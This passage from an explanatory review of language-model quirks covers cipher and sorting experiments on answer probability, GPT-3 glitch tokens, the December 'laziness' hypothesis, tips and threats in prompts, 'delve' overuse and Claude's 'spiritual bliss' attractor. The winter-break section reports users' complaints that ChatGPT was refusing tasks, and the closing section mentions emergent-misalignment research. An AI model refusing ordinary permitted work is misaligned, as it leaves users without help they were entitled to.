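The first prediction, that accuracy should rise with the probability of the correct output, follows directly. The other two concern what worsens the model's estimates of the first factor. Training data contains few examples of a rare task, so a model should do worse on that task than on an equally simple common one. Rare inputs also appear less often in training, but this should matter only when the task depends on information about the particular input. McCoy and colleagues therefore expected input probability to have the weakest effect.

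All three predictions are that one kind of problem is harder for a model than another, not that the model is incapable of either. Most of the experiments therefore used plain prompts, although better prompting would have raised the scores.

### What the experiments found

The team tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 11 tasks. *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a journal version, added Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0. To vary the answer's probability, the team took 100 sentences from a news site, replaced some words with unlikely ones of the same length, and then shuffled the result. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and finally "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

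These are some of GPT-4's results:

| What varied | Task | Likely or common | Unlikely or rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Decode rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Output | Put reversed words back in order | 97% | 53% |
| Output | Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |
| Output | Form a word from first letters | 76% | 67% |
| Task | Join the first or the second letters of words | 76% | 3% |
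| Task | Sort words alphabetically or in reverse | 80% | 32% |
| Task | Compute 9/5 x + 32 or 7/5 x + 31 | 33% | 0% |
| Input | Encode in rot-13 | 21% | 11% |
| Input | Give a public figure's birthday | 99% | 23% |

The common formula in the table converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. Input probability had little effect on most tasks but a large effect on birthdays, an exception the theory allows for because a model can only know birthdays from its training text.

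Shuffled sentences might be harder for some reason other than their probability. A more specific test changed a single word in each sentence, as with "owl", so the theory predicted which mistake the models would make as well as how often they would fail. Both GPT models gave the more probable original wording more often than the correct, altered wording. GPT-4 turned "chanted" into "changed" and "otters" into "others". With rot-10, a cipher it could hardly decode, it often produced famous quotations, including the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be". This is what one would expect if the model got almost no information from the encoded text and its answer depended on which text was most probable.

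Because the alphabet has 26 letters, applying rot-13 twice restores the original text, so encoding and decoding are the same operation. Yet GPT-4 did better when the correct output was English than when it was gibberish, decoding 51% of the ordinary sentences correctly but encoding only 21%. Since the rule is the same in both directions, the difference is hard to attribute to its difficulty.

Sorting provides a good control for testing the effect of task frequency. In a large sample of web text, mentions of alphabetical order were about 150 times as common as mentions of reverse alphabetical order. Mentions of ascending and descending numerical order were about equally common, and GPT-4 scored 82% on ascending order and 80% on descending. A general difficulty with sorting backwards would have lowered the descending score too.

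Some results fit the prediction less well. GPT-4 decoded shifts of 1 and 3 better than rot-13, although rot-13 is by far the most common of the three on the web. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text may have contained a different mix of shifts. When counting, GPT-3.5 did slightly better with rare words than with common ones, the reverse of the prediction. With a shift of 2, GPT-4 decoded "decision" as "decryption", which is generally a less likely word, apparently because the instructions had mentioned ciphers.

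The experiments also varied the test questions but not the training. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) partly filled that gap by adding examples of chosen tasks to the training data at controlled rates. Models better represented the features needed for a task when the task had appeared more often, and larger models represented them better than smaller ones. This supports the idea that frequency is a cause of the task effect. The equivalent experiment for output probability would make certain answers more common in the training text without adding any ciphers, then test whether the model decodes those answers better.

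### Correct steps and wrong answers

A model that writes out its reasoning can apply the rule letter by letter, which should leave less room for guessing. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) tested this in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, using seven-letter strings that ranged from common words such as "shrines" to nonsense such as "xcbrouw". Every string was two tokens long, so differences in tokenization could not explain the results. Step-by-step prompts raised GPT-4's average accuracy to 32%, from near zero for most shifts. But accuracy still ranged from 26% for the least likely answers to 70% for the most likely.

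Because the model wrote down each letter, the team could compare its steps with its final answer. These are the results for 100 common words and 100 nonsense strings with a shift of 4:

| Written steps | Final answer | Common words | Nonsense strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 19 | 7 |
| Correct | Wrong | 7 | 14 |
| Wrong | Correct | 34 | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 40 | 78 |

With nonsense strings, GPT-4 worked out all the letters correctly in 21 cases but gave a different final answer in 14 of those 21. With common words, it reached the right answer despite faulty steps 34 times. The same tendency toward probable answers introduces errors with nonsense strings and corrects them with common words, as in the calculation with "owl" and "own".

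Accuracy also depended on the size of the shift. It fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12 and rose again toward 25, as if GPT-4 were counting in whichever direction was shorter and sometimes miscounting. The exception was a jump in accuracy at 13, the shift that would take the most counting but is also the most familiar. GPT-4 was almost perfect when Prabhakar and colleagues gave it an equivalent task with numbers in place of letters, so it could do the arithmetic.

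### What remained in a reasoning model

OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was a stronger test because it was trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that o1 did much better than earlier models on many of the tasks, but its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely.

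The effect of task frequency had almost disappeared from o1's scores. The model did about equally well on the common and rare versions of five tasks, but it was so close to perfect on several that a difference could not have shown up. The team therefore made two tasks harder. When all the words in a list began with "i", o1 was much better at sorting them in alphabetical order than in reverse. When the messages in a shift cipher were less likely, it decoded a shift of 13 better than a shift of 12.

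OpenAI hides o1's reasoning but reports how many tokens it used. In all four tasks that varied the answer's probability, o1 also tended to use more tokens for unlikely answers. It scored 100% when forming words from first letters and 99.9% when forming them from second letters, but used far more tokens for the second letters. So longer reasoning can compensate for the difficulty without removing it. However, token counts are not a reliable sign that a task is rare, since they were almost the same within three of the five task pairs.

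### Models of 2025 and 2026

By 2026, scores on such short tasks had become much less informative. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) includes a letter-counting test of six models, which together scored 80.3% without reasoning and 99.3% with a high reasoning setting. Two Claude models scored 100% in both conditions. The test didn't vary how likely the answers were, but a score of 99.3% leaves little room for any factor to change it.

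Longer tasks can bring the errors back. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) made easy problems more tedious without making them harder in principle, and even reasoning models such as o1 began to fail. If a model gets each step right 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes 1,000 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. The models also made more errors when logic problems used unfamiliar vocabulary, which is consistent with an effect of input probability.

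*Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6-plus on copying strings of 1,000 letters, each made by repeating a short block of a's and b's and then flipping some letters at random. A flipped letter is an unlikely continuation of the pattern, so the probability account predicts that a model will tend to restore the pattern there. A model could also lose its place because the blocks look so alike, but it would then skip or repeat blocks. Sorting the errors into these two kinds would show whether probability is responsible.

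For ciphers, *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) offers a simpler design, with 25 texts of English words and 25 of nonsense words at several shifts. Running it on current models with reasoning off and on, and recording token counts as well as scores, would measure how much of the effect remains. The results for o1 suggest that answer probability should now mainly affect the length of reasoning, and should affect accuracy only when the task is long or the model has to answer immediately.

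### How much the theory really predicted

McCoy and colleagues describe their work as going from why to how to what, the reverse of the order that Holtzman and colleagues recommended. Their success shows that description doesn't have to come first. An ordinary test of rot-13 would use ordinary sentences and miss the effect, because nobody would think to try unlikely ones.

But the team started with some evidence. Razeghi and colleagues had shown in 2022 that models do arithmetic better with numbers that are common in their training text. McKenzie and colleagues had found that models asked to repeat a sentence with a typo often correct it, which is close to turning "owl" into "own". The predictions also appeared in the same paper as the results, so outsiders can't check which came first. The paper's new contributions were the claim that one cause should affect many unrelated tasks and the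 tests on tasks chosen to check that claim. The theory also relied on earlier descriptive work, because identifying rare ciphers and sorting orders required counting them in web text.

The theory is also hard to refute. It predicts that models will do better when the answer is likely, but not by how much, and it allows the difference to vanish when a model is nearly perfect or nearly always wrong. The clearest evidence against it would be a model with middling scores that did equally well on likely and unlikely answers. Claude 3 came close when forming words from first letters, a task where the probability of the answer had no significant effect, but it showed the effect on other tasks.

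The results also don't show that these effects are specific to next-word prediction. The journal version acknowledges that any system that models the probability of text would probably favor likely answers, and that any system that learns from examples would probably do better on common tasks.

### Whether it predicts the other quirks

*Embers of Autoregression* traces 11 effects to the way models are built and trained, including sensitivity to tokenization and the memorizing of repeated sentences. Glitch tokens broadly fit this list, since a model should do badly with a token that hardly ever appeared in its training data. But the theory doesn't predict that " SolidGoldMagikarp" would come out as "distribute", because "distribute" is not a likelier version of the same string.

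This account makes conflicting predictions about the reversal curse. A question about Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son has a rare name in the input, which should make it harder, and a famous name in the output, which should make it easier. The birthday results suggest that the input should matter more when a model has to recall a fact, which would fit GPT-4's poor performance at naming celebrities from their parents' names. But rarity can't explain the failures with invented celebrities, because GPT-3 had seen each name and its description equally often.

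The theory concerns which text is probable, so it does not cover position effects or attention sinks. The goblin habit goes against its main prediction, since "goblin" is an unlikely word in an answer about software. McCoy and colleagues deliberately left post-training out of their analysis, and OpenAI traced the spread of the goblins to a reward used in post-training. Applying the same approach to post-training would mean working out what the reward favors before looking at the model's answers. OpenAI could have used the reward to score playful and plain answers to the same questions before training began, and it might have found the preference for goblins before any user did.

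## Quirks that faded or stayed unexplained

Not every well-known quirk became an explained phenomenon. The table sorts five others by what researchers had established by December 2026. People talk about most of them less than they used to, but that isn't evidence that the effects weren't real.

| Quirk | Is the effect real? | Is the cause known? | Can anyone still test it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's themed replies to " petertodd" and " Leilan" | Yes | Only for the erratic part | Not in the original models |
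| GPT-4 working less in December | Not replicated | – | Not in the original model |
| Better answers after tips, threats or "take a deep breath" | Weaker than claimed | – | In newer models |
| Overuse of "delve" | Yes | Partly | In open models |
| Claude's drift toward spiritual themes | Yes, and not only in Claude | No | In newer models |

### GPT-3 and the villain " petertodd"

As with other glitch tokens, under-training explains why GPT-3 gave erratic answers about " petertodd", but not why so many of those answers were about villains. Watkins (2023) describes the discovery of this pattern in *The ‘ petertodd’ phenomenon*. Polite requests to repeat the token had produced only the usual nonsense, but when Watkins added "immediately" and an exclamation mark, davinci-instruct-beta spelled out, letter by letter, "nothing is fair in this world of madness". The token probably comes from the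 name of a Bitcoin developer, but the villain in the replies has nothing to do with the developer.

Watkins then asked the same model which character from various stories was most closely related to " petertodd", and collected 250 replies per story. For most stories, the most common answer was a villain, such as the Master for Doctor Who (151 replies), Voldemort for Harry Potter (89), Sauron for The Lord of the Rings (78) and Satan for the Bible (75). A later version, text-davinci-003, gave more favorable answers, choosing the priest Melchizedek from the Bible and the android Data from Star Trek, though it also linked the token to powerful AI systems, including the comic-book robot Ultron.

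For the link to AI, Watkins ran controls. "Petertogg" is an invented name that looks similar, and " gmaxwell" is another glitch token that also comes from a Bitcoin developer's name. The figures are the share of text-davinci-003's replies that mentioned AI:

| Question | " petertodd" | "petertogg" | " gmaxwell" |
|---|---|---|---|
| What do you get when you cross it with language? | About 35% | About 4% | 6% |
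| What if it steered human civilization? | Almost 60% | About 4% | About 4% |
| Tell me something reassuring about it | About 15% | 0% | 0% |

So the cause can't be the name's spelling, its connection to cryptocurrency, or the mere fact that it is a glitch token. The exact rates mean less, because Watkins found these questions while looking for striking replies.

" Leilan" had a gentler theme. When Watkins asked text-davinci-003 for a poem about " petertodd", it usually wrote about something else. Of 2,000 poems, 1,042 mentioned Leilan and 12 mentioned " petertodd". Watkins also had three GPT-3 models complete the phrase "Leilan is the archetype of" 500 times each. The word "goddess" appeared in 93% of the completions from text-davinci-003, 67% of those from davinci-instruct-beta and 43% of those from the base model, davinci.

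The name comes from Puzzle & Dragons, a Japanese mobile game in which Leilan is a fire dragon. Watkins suggests that GPT-3 combined this character with texts about Tell Leilan, an archaeological site in Syria where people would have worshipped the goddess Ishtar for centuries. This could explain why 87% of text-davinci-003's completions mentioned Mesopotamia. But only 6% of the base model's completions and 1% of davinci-instruct-beta's did, so the site can't explain the goddess in those models. "Leilan" also sounds like a woman's name, and comparing it with invented feminine-sounding names would show how much of the theme comes from the sound.

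There is no similar explanation for the villains. The embedding of " petertodd" may have happened to point in a direction that GPT-3 used for hostile characters. The token would then act like a steering vector for that kind of character. Researchers with the model's weights could easily check this by comparing the embedding with those of famous heroes and villains, then shifting it slightly to see whether the theme went away.

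OpenAI never released the weights of these three GPT-3 models, and it announced in *GPT-4 API general availability* that the models would become unavailable on January 4, 2024. " petertodd" is not a token in GPT-4's vocabulary. GPT-2 and GPT-J still have the token and their weights are public, but the themes varied so much between versions of GPT-3 that an explanation found in GPT-J might not apply to any of those versions.

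### The winter break hypothesis

In late 2023, users complained that ChatGPT had become lazy and was refusing tasks. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* quotes OpenAI's reply that this "certainly isn't intentional" and that it was looking into a fix. ChatGPT is told the current date, and some users suggested it might have learned from human text to slow down in December, as people do.

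Rob Lynch, who worked at a legal data company, tested this on GPT-4 Turbo. He gave it the same programming task each time, with a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) that gave the date as either May or December. The 477 answers in each group averaged 4,298 characters for May and 4,086 for December, a difference of about 5%. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the date had no effect, was below 0.0000003.

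The effect was small despite the tiny p-value. Lynch's figures imply that answer lengths within each group had a standard deviation of roughly 640 characters, so the gap between the groups was only about a third of a standard deviation. If someone picked one answer from each group at random, the December answer would be the shorter one about 59% of the time. According to SlashGear's *Here Is The Reason Behind ChatGPT's Lazy Responses*, the researcher Ian Arawjo could not reproduce the difference and objected that users would not notice one so small.

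The failed replication is the more serious problem, although how serious depends on how many answers it included. A test needs about 140 answers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as Lynch's. According to DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?*, Arawjo also pointed out that Lynch's statistical test assumes answer lengths are normally distributed, and they aren't. This matters less, because with 477 answers in each group the averages are still close to normally distributed.

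Even a successful replication would not have confirmed the winter explanation. Lynch compared two months on one task, and almost any change to a prompt can slightly alter answer length. A proper test would use all twelve months and many tasks. If the model had learned to write less around the winter holidays, answers should be shortest around December and hardly differ between, say, May and June. If the lengths varied without any pattern, the differences would only reflect the prompt's wording.

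The hypothesis also fits the original complaints poorly, because users described refusals, while Lynch measured slightly shorter programs. CIO Dive mentions unintended changes to the model as a simpler possible explanation. Researchers at Stanford and Berkeley had reported in July 2023 that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were getting worse over time at some tasks. Nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether this had happened again. The date effect is best classed as not replicated, and the cause of the refusals as unknown.

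### Tips, threats and deep breaths

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind had language models search for prompts that would help PaLM 2 solve grade-school math problems. One of the best began "Take a deep breath" and then asked the model to work step by step. It raised accuracy to 80.2%, compared with 71.8% for the well-known phrase "Let's think step by step" and 34.0% for no instruction. The part about breathing attracted most of the attention, but it probably contributed little to PaLM 2's gain, since "Break this down", which the search also found, scored 79.9%.

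Claims about tipping language models spread in late 2023 after a small test on social media in which GPT-4 Turbo wrote longer answers when the user promised money. In May 2025, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that "models tend to do better if you threaten them", according to Search Engine Journal.

In *I'll pay you or I'll kill you* (2025), Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at Wharton's Generative AI Labs tested tips and threats on difficult academic questions and found no meaningful effect on performance. According to Aktagon's *Do Threats and Tips Actually Improve AI Performance?* (2026), the team compared nine prompts with a baseline on two benchmarks, using GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o4-mini and two of Google's Gemini Flash models, with nearly 5,000 trials for each prompt and model. With that many trials, chance would typically shift the difference between two prompts by only about one percentage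 point, so a general gain of three points on those questions would probably have shown up.

Results on single questions changed much more, with gains of up to 36%. This may explain why so many people believed these prompts worked, since a user who tried a threat on one hard question could see a real improvement. But Meincke and colleagues found no way to predict which questions would benefit from which prompt.

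Some of those gains must also be due to chance. Suppose each question gets 25 attempts per prompt, which is what 5,000 trials allow for a set of 200 questions. If a model's true accuracy on a question is 50% with either prompt, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{25} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{25}} \approx 0.14$$

or 14 points. A gain of 36 points is then about 2.5 standard errors, which would happen by luck roughly once in 200 questions. With nine prompts and five models, a search for the largest gain has thousands of chances to find one.

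The study measured accuracy, so it doesn't contradict the earlier claim that a tip makes answers longer. It also didn't test whether a threat makes an agent work longer on a programming task. But the popular advice was wrong about accuracy on hard questions for these five models, and showing that it works for newer ones would require a test of similar scale.

### Why models overuse "delve"

After the release of ChatGPT, words such as "delve", "intricate" and "realm" became noticeably more common in scientific writing, and readers learned to treat them as signs of AI. Unlike the winter effect, this increase was easy to confirm by counting words, but it was unclear why models prefer them.

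A popular explanation in 2024 for language models' overuse of "delve" was dialect. AI companies often hire people in African countries to rate answers, and "delve" is reportedly more common in Nigerian business English than in American or British English, so the raters might have rewarded a word that sounded normal to them. This would require that raters from those countries scored many of the answers and preferred those with "delve" to otherwise similar ones. OpenAI hasn't published the records that would settle either point. The explanation also needs to account for the other overused words, which its proponents seldom mention.

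*Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) considered a wider range of causes. The model might have learned from its training text that scientific writing often uses words such as "delve", or the architecture, training algorithm, human feedback or settings such as temperature might favor them. The study found no evidence that the training text, architecture or algorithm was responsible, and its comparison of models was consistent with a role for human feedback. However, participants who judged texts seemed to react differently to "delve" than to the other words, possibly because "delve" was notorious by then.

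*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) tested human feedback more directly. It identified words that a Llama model had probably come to favor through preference training, in which developers train a model on people's choices between answers. It then imitated the rating process by showing people different versions of a text, and they systematically preferred versions with certain words.

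Even a slight preference can have a large effect. A standard way to model such choices gives each answer a reward $r$ and assumes that people choose answer A over answer B with probability

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If raters choose the version with "delve" 55% of the time, the difference in reward is $\ln(0.55/0.45)$, or about 0.2. Preference training usually includes a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the original model. The best model under that penalty multiplies the odds of each choice by

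$$e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, the odds of writing "delve" become about 7.4 times as high. (The 55% is invented.) Training could turn a preference too weak for any single rater to notice into a habit that readers notice.

OpenAI found the same kind of process behind the goblins, but the evidence here is less complete. The experiment showed that people prefer certain words, and comparing models can show that post-training makes those words more frequent. However, post-training also includes supervised fine-tuning, which could introduce the same words. To isolate the effect of preference training, researchers could train one copy of an open model on a preference dataset and another on the same dataset edited so that "delve" is equally common in the preferred and rejected answers. If only the copy trained on the unedited data overused the word, preference training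 would be the cause.

Testing the dialect explanation would require another experiment, in which raters from several countries judge the same pairs of texts. Until then, preference training is the best-supported cause of the overuse, and the raters' dialect is one guess about where the preference came from.

### Claude's drift toward spiritual themes

In May 2025, Anthropic described a stranger habit in the system card for its Claude 4 models, a report on their behavior and safety. It had connected two copies of Claude Opus 4 and given them almost no instructions beyond phrases like "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of the conversations, the two copies soon began discussing consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by turn 30 most had turned to themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or empty messages that stood for silence. Across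 200 conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per conversation, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji.

Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor. An attractor is a state that a system tends to reach from many starting points. The company said the behavior emerged without intentional training for it.

Later accounts often overstate how regularly the "spiritual bliss" state occurred. The post *'Spiritual bliss' attractor state* says that about 100% of open-ended conversations reach it, but the system card gives 90–100% only for the early talk about consciousness, and "most" for the spiritual themes. When the two copies of Claude could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, expressing much gratitude but typically not reaching the final stage. But the state also appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety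 tests, where Claude had a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one.

#### Whether it is specific to Claude

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had copies of the same model debate 20 controversial topics, usually for 20 turns. They converted each reply into a vector that represents its meaning and found that different models ended in different regions. To measure this, they divided the average squared distance between one model's final replies and those of the nearest other model by the spread of the first model's own replies. All eight models scored above 1, which Ko and Geiping take as a sign of separate end states. But the score can never be 1 or less, because it always equals

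$$1 + \frac{W_B + \lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert^2}{W_A}$$

where $W$ is the spread of each model's replies and $\mu$ their average position. Two models with exactly the same set of final replies would score 2, and four of the eight scored less than that. The repeated runs are better evidence. With different random seeds, the models that Ko and Geiping retested ended in similar places, and models also separated when they had no side to defend.

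The post *models have some pretty funny attractor states* gives more examples from free conversations. One pair of models produced policy documents with no philosophy in them. Copies of the open model Olmo got stuck repeating empty assistant phrases, such as thanks, to each other, sometimes by the second turn. Drifting into a repetitive state is therefore common, and the state need not be spiritual.

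In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) let models talk to copies of themselves for 60 messages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached the spiritual state, and so did models from Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba. This makes it harder to defend any explanation that relies on something only Anthropic did.

#### Rival explanations

Scott Alexander, in *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, offers the best-known explanation. Anthropic presumably trained Claude to be friendly, compassionate, open-minded and curious, and the most natural character with those traits is "kind of a hippie". Each copy then reflects the other's tone back slightly more strongly. If a bias starts at strength $b_0$ and every reply multiplies it by $g$, its strength after $n$ replies is

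$$b_n = g^n\, b_0$$

With $g = 1.1$, the bias has only doubled after seven replies but is 17 times as strong after 30. These numbers are invented, but this kind of growth could explain why conversations that end at turn seven never become spiritual. It may also explain why ordinary users rarely see the effect. If a person brings the conversation back to practical matters and halves the bias with each message, the bias shrinks by 45% per exchange.

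The amplification part of this explanation is plausible for any model. The part about Claude's character is harder to reconcile with the results from other companies' models. Those companies may have trained a similar character, since they all want a friendly and curious assistant. Newer models may also have learned the pattern from text written by Claude, or from the many articles published about the bliss attractor since 2025.

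Another explanation, from the blogger nostalgebraist, is summarized in *The bliss attractor as entropy minimum*: Claude has a void where a personality should be, and when two such systems talk, spiritual language emerges as an attempt to describe that void. This fits the order of events, since the models talk about their own nature before the spiritual themes appear. It also fits *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025), where a single model told to keep attending to its own processing began to claim experiences. This happened more strongly in newer and larger models. So at least part of the effect doesn't require a second copy of the model.

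*The bliss attractor as entropy minimum* proposes that the conversation settles where the next token is most predictable. If so, entropy, a measure of uncertainty about the next token, should keep falling as the conversation goes on, which researchers could easily measure in an open model. But Olmo's loops are also highly predictable and are not spiritual, so falling entropy could explain the silence and the repeated emoji without explaining the spiritual theme.

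*models have some pretty funny attractor states* suggests that a long and unusual conversation takes a model so far from its training examples that it reverts to behaving like a base model, one without post-training. Lopez-Sola and colleagues found evidence that loosely fits this theory. On a psychological questionnaire, the base version of Llama 3.1 70B described the world as better, safer and more alive than the post-trained version did, so losing some of the post-training might make a model sound more mystical. But they compared only one base model with its post-trained version. And the phrases Olmo repeats are typical of an assistant, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

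These explanations partly overlap, and most of the evidence for them comes from conversations that people interpreted afterwards. Two experiments would help separate them. If the trained character causes the drift, the drift should be stronger in a version of Claude from after character training than in one from before it. Only Anthropic can test this. If talk about the self causes the drift, copies that avoid the subject should stay on ordinary topics however long they talk.

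### When a company withdraws the model

Companies withdraw old models because they cost money to run, and outside researchers can then no longer study the ones with private weights. The completion models that replaced GPT-3 have also been shut down. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives September 28, 2026 as the shutdown date for davinci-002, which replaced the base model that wrote about " petertodd". It lists two dates for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, March 26 and October 23, 2026. Both have passed, so nobody outside OpenAI can repeat Lynch's test on the model that people complained about.

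OpenAI is also retiring some of the models used in the Wharton test. Its shutdown date for o4-mini was October 23, and it will withdraw the remaining versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on January 14, 2027. It announced this three months in advance, although its stated minimum for generally available models is six months. Preview models, which are often the ones people are discussing when a quirk appears, can be withdrawn with two weeks' notice.

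Watkins saved thousands of GPT-3's replies, and researchers can still count the villains in them. But saved replies don't show how the model would have answered a different prompt, so researchers can't add a control that Watkins didn't think of, such as asking about an invented name that sounds like Leilan.

Research on better-understood quirks also depends on access to the models. The original emergent misalignment experiments used fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o, which will shut down when GPT-4o does. OpenAI has already closed fine-tuning to new customers and will stop accepting new jobs from existing customers on January 6, 2027. Research on emergent misalignment can continue because open models also show it. Research on the goblins is more at risk because they appeared in OpenAI's own models. GPT-5.1, whose launch led to the first complaints, is due to shut down on April 1, 2027.
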